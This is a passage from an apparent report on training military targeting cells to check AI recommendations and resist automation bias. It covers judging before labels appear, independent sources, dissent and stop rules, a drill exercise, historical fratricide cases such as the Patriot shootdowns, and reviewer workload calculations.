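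| Known limits | Guess how often the software is wrong for each type of vehicle, distance and background, then see the test results | 1 hour |
| Base rates | Count out the correct and false alerts for two areas where the unit works | 45 minutes |
| Failure cases | Judge 80 images, of which the software gets 24 wrong: eight missed vehicles, eight wrong labels and eight boxes around harmless objects | 2 hours |
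| Changed conditions | Judge 40 images taken in snow, in smoke, at dusk or with new camouflage, after predicting where the software will do worse | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Review | Go through their own errors on the recordings | 45 minutes |

In the session on known limits, having analysts guess the software's limits before they see the list helps them notice where their impression of it is wrong. The list should be as concrete as the white trailer example. An entry such as "often labels cranes as launchers when seen from above" helps an analyst decide which labels to check, while "may make errors in complex environments" could apply to any of them. The list also needs a column for conditions in which nobody has tested the software, because analysts can easily mistake a lack of recorded errors for evidence that it works well there.

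The failure cases include all three types of error because practice with one may not carry over to another. The software is wrong in 30 per cent of these images so that the analysts see enough failures in two hours. That is probably far more often than on operations, and the instructor has to tell them this and give them the best estimate of the real rate. Otherwise they may go back to work and reject advice that is usually right.

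Analysts learn the answer after each image, while they still remember why they decided as they did. The instructor also counts how many wrong outputs each person accepts and how many right ones they reject. Someone who accepts only four of the 24 wrong outputs but rejects 20 of the 56 right ones needs practice in telling the two apart, and another warning about automation bias would probably make his performance worse.

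The session on changed conditions prepares people for errors that aren't on the list yet. At Scarlet Dragon, soldiers themselves noticed an algorithm getting worse when the weather changed. Analysts can practice noticing such problems by predicting which images will cause trouble. Wrong predictions are useful too, because if analysts expect snow to confuse the software and it doesn't, they can focus on something else.

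A new software version also changes the conditions of use, and release notes are a poor way to teach people about it. When Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and added driver alerts through a software update, drivers got an optional text summary and no training, according to Kahn and colleagues. User videos suggest that the instructions were easy to ignore. Kahn and colleagues also cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to other systems that might be less capable. Instructors should therefore begin training on a new model with what it does worse than the old one.

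One day of training won't be enough, since differences in trust that people bring from training can disappear during a single test. The unit could add a few failure cases, with the software on, to the 15 minutes its analysts already spend each week on recorded frames. It could take these cases from its own logs, so that when one analyst finds an error, the other 11 can learn from it the following week. A new system has no such log, so the instructor will have to borrow cases from the developer's test data or have another unit build decoys.

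Staff officers who use language models can follow the same plan with different material. Their failure cases might be a summary that omits the only report of a flood, a reference to a document that doesn't exist, and a guess presented as a finding. An instructor can create these by editing good summaries, but the model's own mistakes are better if the unit has kept any. A planted mistake may stand out from the surrounding text, and officers would then learn to spot the instructor's style.

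## Practising checks, challenge and override

The analysts who took the one-day lesson know that their software sometimes labels cranes as launchers. Back at work, one of them sees a box marked "launcher" while a captain waits for her answer. She knows the label could be wrong, but she has perhaps a minute to work out what to do about it. She needs a few actions she has practised often enough to carry out when she is tired.

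A unit can drill analysts in five habits: recording their own judgement before they see the AI's advice, opening one independent source, asking what evidence would show the advice to be wrong, stating any disagreement aloud and, if necessary, stopping the process. Recording a judgement first has the most direct experimental support. The case for the other four depends more on reasoning and on practice in other professions.

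### Judging before the label appears

Medical educators can teach doctors about bias in advance, or they can interrupt the decision with a checklist, a pause or a requirement to rule out another diagnosis. Psychologists call these interruptions cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested them with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They recruited 199 people online, showed them pictures of meals, and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a substitute. A simulated AI recommended a substitute and was right about three times in four.

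Each participant used two of several designs. Some showed the recommendation and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to do one of three things before seeing the advice: give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button. Others worked without AI.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
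| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who got the answer right despite wrong advice, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The overall score rose by only one point. Wrong advice came with a quarter of the questions, so the 19-point gain on those questions should have raised the overall score by almost five points. The smaller rise suggests that people with forcing did slightly worse when the AI was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also describes forcing as reducing reliance on correct advice. A commander might accept that loss for a list of buildings to bomb, but not for a spare-parts forecast.

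Buçinca and colleagues also measured how much participants enjoy mental effort, a trait called need for cognition, and split them into a higher and a lower half. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs helped both halves find the right ingredient. But only the higher half became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing a substitute. That half also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the plain explanations, while the lower half had no clear preference. A commander who asks analysts who enjoy mental effort whether to keep the procedure may therefore hear complaints from the people it helps most.

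Forcing methods don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three such methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on predictions of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The methods failed most markedly among people who didn't enjoy mental effort.

The meal experiment found no significant difference between the three forcing designs, so it doesn't show that judging first is better than a 30-second delay. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested judging first by itself with 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight had to record their own diagnosis before they could see it.

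Judging first made the radiologists more independent of the AI, but hardly better at deciding when to defer to it. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its result from the start agreed with it 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who judged first. On the findings with the most reliable answers, judging first raised accuracy from 62 to 66 per cent when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 96 to 94 per cent when the AI was right. These are small differences between small groups. The radiologists who judged first changed only 5 per cent of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion in those disagreements.

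It caused no detectable delay, as both groups averaged just over three minutes an image. But with so few people and such varied speeds, the experiment could have missed a difference of a minute.

Romeo and Conti's review of 35 studies, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), describes a study of medical diagnosis in which doctors who judged first tended to cling to their opinion when the AI disagreed and to become too trusting when it agreed. Similarly, an analyst who guesses "launcher" from a blurred image may treat the same answer from the software as confirmation, even if the same blur misled both. Another study found that people relied more on the AI when they had little time for the final decision, and more on themselves when they had longer for the first look. A unit that allows a careful first look but then rushes the final decision could lose some of the benefit.

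In the drill, the software keeps the box on the screen but hides the label, and the analyst writes down what she sees and how sure she is. Fifteen seconds may be enough for one vehicle. If the software can't hide labels, the unit can still practise on recorded frames, but its analysts can't use the procedure on live feeds. She can still see from the box that the software found something there, and the drill doesn't help her find vehicles the software missed.

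### A second source and a hard question

A rule that makes the analyst open a second source helps if she would not otherwise have looked. It can't prevent strong automation bias, the term *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* uses for cases in which people know about the contrary evidence and follow the advice anyway.

The source used for a check also has to be independent of the software. Suppose the software mislabels 10 vehicles in 100 and a second sensor is wrong just as often. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about one vehicle in 100 on average. If the second source is a report based on the software's labels, both will be wrong about the same 10, and the analyst will be more confident after checking. With two video feeds labelled by the same model, the number of shared errors will be somewhere in between. Trainees should therefore practise tracing a report back to the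 person or system that first made the claim.

Before she opens the source, she should decide what would change her mind. *Do as AI say* reports experiments in which physicians often failed to dismiss wrong advice, and it suggests that advice may direct people's attention to the features that fit it. Someone looking for a launcher will notice eight wheels and a long tube, but a crane lorry may appear to have both. If she first writes "a crane would have a hook", she knows to look for one. The question doesn't help if her answer is too vague to test, such as "anything unusual". Asking a chatbot for objections isn't an adequate substitute. In the Princeton number game, fewer people found the rule with a chatbot told to contradict them than with randomly chosen examples.

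At the pace Army leaders hope for, a 20-person cell would have 72 seconds per decision. If the first judgement takes 15 seconds, the question 10 and the video 40, seven seconds remain, which is too little time to read forty intercepts. Unless commanders allow more time, a unit has to choose which advice gets the full procedure. Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving forcing for cases where it is likely to improve the decision. For a targeting cell, these might be disagreements between analyst and software, targets near civilians and conditions on the list of known weaknesses. The unit should add a few cases at random, because an analyst and the software can agree and both be wrong.

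### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

Many systems give reasons for their advice, but these reasons may not help people find mistakes. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Very simple explanations can mislead people, and complex ones can overload them.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* treats checking as a matter of costs and benefits. In a simple version of this idea, a person checks advice if

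q × B > c,

where q is the chance she gives to the advice being wrong, B is what she gains by catching an error, and c is the effort of checking. An explanation can lower c by showing her where to look. It can also lower q by making the system seem competent, in which case she checks less. An arrow pointing to the supposed launch tubes lowers c, because she can look at that spot and see whether there are tubes. A note that the vehicle "matches 200 known launchers" lowers q and leaves her no better able to check this one.

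The experiments fit this account fairly well. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. Participants solved mazes, where a good explanation can make a wrong route easy to spot, but few intelligence questions have answers that are so easy to check.

Even an explanation that shows people where to look can narrow their search. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 92 radiologists who read mammograms with heatmaps, which colour the areas the AI responded to. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right and tended to encourage over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. The overall differences between groups were not significant. In the Israeli targeting experiments, added detail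 also made people more willing to rely on the machine, but that doesn't show they had checked it.

Trainees may not know which explanations influence them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. A simple explanation had no more influence than the AI's recommendation alone, and how useful the doctors found it was unrelated to how much it affected their prescriptions. An instructor who asks trainees which explanations they found helpful therefore learns little about which ones influenced them.

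Romeo and Conti put more faith in the effort people make to verify advice. In the personnel-selection experiment that timed how long people looked at the evidence, those who checked more thoroughly also made better decisions, though they may already have been more careful or capable. Telling participants that the system could err made them check more, but stressing their responsibility made no significant difference. An officer who reminds his cell that it is accountable for a decision is therefore probably not helping it much.

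Explanations also usually present only one side. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that current forcing designs still explain only the machine's own decision, and proposes decision support organised around hypotheses. An analyst can do a little of this by hand if she writes "launcher" and "crane" at the top of two columns and puts each piece of evidence under the one it favours. Evidence that fits both vehicles equally, such as eight wheels, goes in neither column.

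The wording of advice also affects people's decisions. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, a biased algorithm led clinicians and non-experts to choose police help more often in emergencies involving African-American or Muslim men when it recommended an action, but not when it only attached a descriptive flag. Even if the analyst can't change the software's wording, she can choose how she reports its output. "The software has labelled a long vehicle beside the school as a launcher" leaves the captain more to decide than "launcher, recommend strike".

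### Speaking up and stopping

A correct judgement doesn't help if the captain never hears it, and the pairs of students in the flight simulator did no better than individuals. Co-pilots learn to question the captain as part of crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and decisions. Members of a targeting cell could do the same in less than ten seconds by stating the evidence, their doubt and their request: "There's a hook on the boom. I think it's a crane. I want the earlier video before we nominate it."

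Challenge fails when junior people wait to hear what the senior officer thinks, so she should give her opinion last. It can also fail when people disagree with the machine but consider the matter settled, which may be why the radiologists sought fewer second opinions. A unit can require the analyst to announce every disagreement with the software, even when she expects to be wrong.

Anyone in the cell should be able to stop a nomination, and everyone should know what happens next. The person who stops it names the missing evidence, someone fetches it, and the officer in charge decides whether to resume. Without these rules, people can end up arguing about the stop or ignoring it. But the target may escape during the delay, and if it is a launcher about to fire, people may die.

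Exercises should include some cases in which the software correctly advises holding fire, because overriding it isn't always the cautious choice, as the USS Vincennes incident showed.

There is some evidence that drills help people judge AI proposals faster and more accurately. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) tested 40 young military aircrew in a virtual-reality cockpit. While flying low over terrain, the aircrew received ten proposals from simulated AI drones, each stating where a target lay in relation to a landmark, with a picture to check it against. They had ten seconds to call each statement correct or incorrect, and half were wrong.

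After the first flight, 18 of them spent 45 minutes at an ordinary computer practising on 160 similar problems, with feedback after each one. The next day, their error rate had fallen from 48 to 25 per cent, compared with a fall from 51 to 43 per cent for the 22 who had no practice. Those who practised also answered about a second and a half faster than before. This was a large gain for so little practice, and it carried over to the cockpit.

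At the start, however, both groups were wrong about half the time on a question with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing. The drill taught them to do a spatial task that they couldn't do before. Judging the drones' proposals requires that skill, but learning it doesn't show that the drill reduced automation bias. People still answered wrongly on one proposal in four, and Hurault and colleagues don't state whether they assigned people to the groups at random. Despite the title, each person trained alone, so the experiment can't show whether crews would have corrected one another.

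### Making dissent somebody's job

Higher headquarters also face groupthink, in which members keep their doubts to themselves to preserve agreement. AI could make this worse if each member assumes that the others have good reason to trust an AI recommendation. One proposed remedy is a standing challenge function, a person or office whose regular work is to question AI recommendations and the assumptions behind them. It would work alongside AI education and institutional changes, since a well-taught officer can do little if nobody wants to hear objections.

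Britain already has many of the methods and institutions it needs to practise challenging AI advice. After the Iraq Inquiry criticised the intelligence behind the 2003 invasion, the Ministry of Defence published a handbook in 2018, *The Good Operation*, that invites everyone involved in planning to make a "reasonable challenge". It recommends outside opinions, wargames and red teams (independent groups that attack a plan to find its weaknesses). Since 2022 the ministry has also had an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which could use the same methods to test AI advice.

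Under the proposal, leaders must also want bad news and act on it. A red team will be ignored if it is too remote from the rest of the organisation, and may start to think like the planners if it is too close to them. An audit trail should record who used AI at each stage. With one, the officers preparing to board the Chinese ship would have known that a chatbot had helped write their report. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, has also recommended offering leaders a short expert briefing just before major decisions that rely on AI-assisted intelligence.

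The evidence for appointed dissenters comes mainly from history. During the Cold War, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment disputed the CIA's figures for the share of the Soviet economy that went to defence, and those figures were inaccurate. In 1976 a group of outside experts called Team B challenged the CIA's view of Soviet military strength, and the CIA eventually revised its estimates. The revised estimates may not have been more accurate, since critics have since argued that Team B exaggerated the Soviet threat. These cases also don't show how many challenges wasted time or spoiled a sound estimate. Both challenges took months, while a targeting cell has only minutes to decide.

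An appointed dissenter can easily become a formality. Colleagues may discount his objections because he would object to anything, or keep quiet about their own doubts because doubting is his job. If he objects to every recommendation, the cell will reject more good advice along with the bad. He will probably be more useful if he has access to the original sources and a narrow task, such as finding the best evidence for one alternative explanation. Rotating the role would give everyone practice.

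Software could do some of this work. IARPA is developing a system that comments on analysts' draft reports, suggests evidence they have overlooked and points out weak reasoning. Its criticism could be unaffected by fatigue or rank. But it could also miss the same errors as the system that produced the original recommendation, particularly if both were trained on similar data, and people may defer to it too. A unit should test it on both sound and flawed drafts.

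### A 20-minute exercise for three people

This invented exercise combines these procedures. In the cell, a sergeant analyses images, a captain selects targets and a major approves nominations. All three have already taken the one-day lesson. They must find rocket launchers around a river town, using recorded imagery and the current version of their software. The instructor can hide the labels and show them a minute later.

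| Minute | What happens | What the cell should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The instructor reads out the task | The major gives the captain the job of searching outside the boxes between nominations, and reminds everyone that they may stop one |
| 2 | A vehicle under a net appears in an unlabelled box | The sergeant writes "lorry, fairly sure" |
| 3 | **Correct advice:** the software labels it a launcher | The sergeant says that she disagrees. The captain opens a second drone's view from the side, which shows launch tubes. She changes her mind and the major approves the nomination |
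| 8 | A long vehicle appears on a building site, in an unlabelled box | The sergeant writes "long boom or tube, can't tell" |
| 9 | **Seeded error:** the software labels it a launcher and ranks it first, citing its length, its eight wheels and an earlier launch nearby. It is a crane | The captain asks what they would see if it were a crane. The sergeant opens an earlier video and finds a hook and cable. She says so and stops the nomination |
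| 11 | Headquarters asks why the target is late | The major explains the evidence and keeps the nomination stopped. The captain warns other cells that use the same software |
| 15 | **Missing alert:** a launcher crosses a bridge at the edge of the picture for 90 seconds, without a box | The captain marks it by hand, the sergeant identifies it and the major decides whether to nominate it |
| 20 | The exercise ends | Everyone writes down the decision they were least sure of |

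The other eight labels are routine and correct. The launcher under the net tests whether the cell can accept a correction, since a cell that rejected every label would also avoid striking the crane. The software's reasons for the crane label are all true, but none of them distinguishes a crane from a launcher. The vehicle on the bridge may be the hardest of the three. Romeo and Conti cite experiments in which people had more trouble noticing a target that the AI had missed than recognising a false alarm. Making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice also can't help when the AI gives none.

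The instructor doesn't tell the cell how many errors to expect. He supplies every extra video after the same 20-second delay, and headquarters presses for an answer on both the real launcher and the crane, so that neither the delay nor the pressure reveals the error. If the cell approves the crane, he lets the exercise continue, because an immediate correction would put everyone on guard just before the launcher crosses the bridge, even though it would teach the lesson sooner. He notes when each person opened a source, spoke or changed a decision, and he will also need these times to score the exercise. In later runs he changes the order and the type of error, and sometimes includes no error at all.

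The debrief takes half an hour and starts with the recording and the sergeant's written judgements rather than people's memories of what they checked. The instructor discusses the launcher under the net first, so that the cell doesn't conclude that good analysts always reject the software. He asks the sergeant what changed her mind. A good answer is that she saw the tubes. It would be worrying if she changed her mind because the software seemed certain, even though the software was right.

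If the cell approved the crane, he looks for the point where somebody could have prevented it. If nobody asked for the earlier video, they need more practice with second sources. If they watched it and overlooked the hook, they need to decide what to look for before they watch. If the captain saw the hook but kept quiet because the major was in a hurry, both of them need to practise having him interrupt her, because more work with images won't help him speak up.

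For the bridge, the instructor replays the 90 seconds without comment and waits for someone to spot the launcher. If the captain had been searching that part of the picture, he may need practice at recognising vehicles. If he had stopped searching to help with the labels, the major needs to protect the captain's search time or give the job to someone else. The cell then spends ten minutes repeating the part that went wrong, using new images. If the problem was that someone didn't speak up, the captain takes the major's role for the repeat.

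## Working conditions that undo the training

In the 20-minute exercise, the cell had only ten labels to judge and never waited long for a second video. The training may be of little use at work, where the same three people may face 100 labels, a broken data link and a general asking why the target list is so short.

The best-documented examples are two accidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which US Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and classifies them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The software was much older than today's AI, but its operators, like targeting officers, had to accept or reject a machine's classification, often in a hurry.

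### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry into the loss of a British Tornado in the early hours of 23 March 2003. The aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

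The software classified the Tornado as a missile because its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that an aircraft coming in to land could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado didn't respond to the query because its IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

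The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and couldn't see the wider air picture. The board thought they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had been able to see it.

The crew were fully trained, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A better course could have taught them to doubt the symbol, but without the codes and the data link they would still have had little to check it against.

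It is unclear how long the crew could have waited. Hawley (2007), in the US Army study *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds to decide, while the RAF board says they had a minute. The two figures may measure different periods, perhaps the whole warning time and the time left after the query. A crew could have radioed the neighbouring battery in a minute, but in ten seconds they could have done little except what they had drilled.

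US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within their procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story. The RAF board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted those rules among the causes of the accident.

### The F/A-18

After the system shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired again. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), they left the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the Army's study of its operators' vigilance after the accidents.

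On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion's fire gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot under pressure that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the interceptor killed the pilot.

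Central Command gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front also reported a missile. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

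A trainer would draw different lessons from the two versions. If Central Command is right, the crews needed practice in asking whether two reports are independent. If Hawley is right, the commanders had added a human check that depended on an order with two meanings, and they could have removed the danger by taking the batteries out of automatic mode. Both problems may have been present, since an officer who is sure a missile is coming will be less careful about the wording of an order.

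The sources also differ on whether the officer should have been disciplined. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a formal reprimand, which Hawley considered unjust, but a Central Command spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Perhaps someone senior rejected the board's recommendation.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

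Patriot therefore shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,000 sorties, but those two aircraft accounted for two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. The two rates differ so much because, as in the farming district, harmless objects far outnumbered targets, here by more than 4,000 to one. The Board concluded that a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust it, would be needed against a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war.

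Training exercises do little good if no one is responsible for fixing the faults they expose. The Board also found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

### What changed afterwards

After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, but if they had, the restriction could have led to more deaths than the two accidents that prompted it.

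The Army also changed its training, and crews now practise on incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not substantially longer, and that the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Crews had already struggled in the first big test of new software after the war. According to Hawley, they completed their training events without reaching the required performance, and still made errors like those of 2003 far too often.

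Hawley is no longer sure that training alone can be enough. The general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it may be unreasonable to expect anyone to do such a job reliably. If so, the commander has to change the job, for example with shorter watches or more people who can see the wider situation.

### The Navy's way

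Kahn and colleagues' study for CSET compares the Army's use of Patriot with the US Navy's use of Aegis, a system that does much the same work. The Army's guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify each radar track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. The Navy can also turn on individual automatic functions, such as sending IFF queries within a certain area, whereas Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing.

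A Navy training manual from 1991 warns crews that IFF equipment may not be working properly and tells them to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that doesn't reply. But if time is short and there is no correct reply, the crew must assume that the contact is an enemy. A Tornado whose IFF had failed might therefore have fared no better against a ship whose crew had little time. The Navy's practices give people more chances to catch an error, but only when they have time to use them.

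They also did not prevent the worst accident of this kind, in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The crew misidentified the aircraft and reported that it was descending when Aegis showed it climbing, according to Kahn and colleagues.

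CSET presents the Vincennes crew's error as bias against the machine, but also writes that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information", which is a different failure. Someone who reads correct data but rejects it may need to learn how accurate the system is, while someone who misreads it under stress needs a clearer display, fewer simultaneous tasks or a colleague to read the numbers aloud. CSET's account is second-hand, so a trainer should check the Navy's own inquiry for what was on the screens before using the case to teach algorithm aversion. The 1991 manual appeared three years after the incident, so it can't show what that crew had learned.

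### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Newspapers claimed that Israeli military analysts approved AI-recommended targets in Gaza after about 20 seconds. The military has rejected that claim and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The newspapers could be right even if that rule exists, because an army can require an independent examination and still set a pace at which busy analysts skip it.

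The figure alone is also weak evidence of the review's quality. Twenty seconds might cover the whole review, or only the final approval after colleagues had spent an hour on the same target. The experiments that found Israeli personnel wary of AI don't settle the question either, since they measured which source people preferred, not how long they took during a war. Better evidence would be a log of which sources each analyst opened and for how long, together with the share of recommendations that analysts rejected. An army that wanted to refute the allegation could have an outside body inspect such a log.

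### The school in Minab

During the 2026 war with Iran, a strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Because Maven was in use at the time, many people have treated the strike as a failure of AI. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion piece in Stanford's student newspaper, relays what Reuters and the Washington Post had reported by April.

| Claim | Basis in April 2026 |
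|---|---|
| US forces hit the school | American investigators believed so |
| The strike killed 168 people from the school, children among them | Press reports |
| The school was on a US target list | The Washington Post |
| The cause was an intelligence error about the location | Probable, according to a preliminary Pentagon review |
| Maven suggested and ranked targets during the war | The Washington Post |
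| Maven nominated the school | Unknown |
| Reviewers gave an AI's output too much weight | Gupta's inference |

A former senior defence official warned the Post not to assume that Maven had nominated the school, saying the site had probably been on target lists for years. The Pentagon's full investigation was still under way. Gupta infers undue deference to AI partly from laboratory research on over-reliance. That research shows that such errors happen, but it does not show that one happened in this case.

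If the entry was years old, reviewers may have trusted an earlier human decision without checking it again, rather than deferred to a machine. Working conditions would still be at fault if the pace left nobody time to ask when someone had last examined the building. Armies prepare many targets long before a war, which allows a careful first review, but the information goes out of date while the approval stays on file. They are most likely to use old entries, and least likely to recheck them, during a fast campaign.

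### How many minutes a reviewer has

Oliverio reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Working out how long a person had to decide is one way to check whether their approval could have been meaningful.

War on the Rocks divides the 24 hours of a day by 1,000 strikes and gets about 86 seconds per decision, as if one person reviewed every target. A commander needs to include the number of reviewers:

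minutes per target = (reviewers × usable minutes per shift) / (targets per shift × reviewers who must see each one).

Suppose a headquarters works in three eight-hour shifts, each with 12 analysts and one military lawyer. Each target needs review by two analysts and the lawyer. After handovers, meals and briefings, each person has 70 per cent of the shift, or 336 minutes, for reviews. The staffing is invented. The daily totals are the average number of strikes per day in the Iran war, the number on its first day, and Maven's reported daily capacity with language models.

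| Targets per day | Targets per shift | Each analyst's time per target | The lawyer's time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 113 | 18 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1,000 | 333 | 6 minutes | 1 minute |
| 5,000 | 1,667 | 73 seconds | 12 seconds |

At 340 targets a day, the analysts have time to examine each one carefully, but the lawyer has only three minutes to judge whether a strike is lawful. Hiring more analysts would not give her more time, and might leave her with less if they nominate more targets. The calculation therefore has to start with the scarcest reviewer, who might be the lawyer, an interpreter or a specialist in civilian harm.

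These figures also overstate the time available for each review, because they leave out nominations that fail, which take just as long to review. If one in four fails, 113 approved targets require about 151 reviews, and the lawyer has just over two minutes per review instead of three. Targets also arrive unevenly. If 40 come in during the hour after dawn, she has about a minute for each unless some can wait. The average over a shift could look acceptable even if she rushed a third of her decisions.

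A commander can also start with the time a proper legal review takes and calculate how many lawyers are needed. If each review takes ten minutes, one lawyer can do 33 in a shift, so 113 targets need four lawyers. With only one lawyer, the headquarters can either strike no more than 33 targets per shift or stop claiming that a lawyer properly reviews each one.

### What waiting costs

Some decisions take anyone more than three minutes to make well. An article in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical commander who is responsible for scores of coalition deaths and is in touch with a faction secretly exploring a ceasefire. He is in a compound near a site of great cultural importance and is preparing to leave. A strike would be lawful, but it would probably end the talks. In British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike is lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it is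 wise. Software can bring them the relevant facts sooner, but they still have to weigh the value of killing the commander against the harm to the talks.

The military case against delay is also strong, since an enemy who escapes may kill people later. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that a mass ballistic missile attack would overwhelm people who tried to approve every shot. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, adds that requiring human control can cause accidents by giving more work to people who are already under stress. Her example is Navy pilots, who are told in their manual to stay out of the loop during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles it more safely than they can.

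The catapult example applies less well to targeting, because engineers can test a launch thousands of times, while the people inside a suspect vehicle may be trying to deceive the software. Kahn's argument is a good reason to automate flight time and fuel calculations, but a weaker reason to speed up the decision to strike.

The two sides can agree on more than it seems, because the cost of waiting differs so much between targets. Let p be the chance that further checking prevents a wrong strike, and H the harm of that strike. Let m be the chance that an enemy does harm because of the delay, and L the harm he does. Waiting is worthwhile if

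p × H > m × L.

If a supposed warehouse will still be there tomorrow, and ten more minutes of checking have a 2 per cent chance of revealing a clinic with 50 people inside, the delay saves one life on average and does almost no harm. If the target is a launcher that may be about to fire at a camp, the same check has a 2 per cent chance of saving five civilians, or 0.1 lives on average, but the delay brings a 50 per cent chance of losing four soldiers, or two lives on average. These numbers are invented and the law doesn't reduce to such a sum, but an army that allows three minutes for each target is giving at least one of them the wrong amount of time.

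Even in an emergency, crews can use the time they have, but the Patriot crews' training to "engage early" made them give up some of it. A crew facing a single track could keep checking it until the last moment when a shot would still work, though commanders would have to leave time for a second shot in case the first missed. In a mass attack, crews couldn't wait that long.

An article in War on the Rocks argues that AI could make review faster and better, for instance by testing each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This could help the lawyer find the weak point in a case sooner. But the article concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can take up the time the machine saved. A headquarters should measure how long reviews take with the new tool before raising the number of targets.

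### What a commander has to change

The commander sets most of these conditions, so training his staff without changing the conditions would solve only part of the problem. He can begin with quotas. If headquarters judges a cell by how many targets it strikes, every rejected nomination looks like lost output, and the analyst who finds the crane lowers her own score. The Army hopes for 1,000 decisions an hour, a measure that also counts dismissed targets, but it still rewards speed, and a cell can reach the number by looking less carefully. Limiting a cell's workload according to its number of reviewers would be safer than setting a quota.

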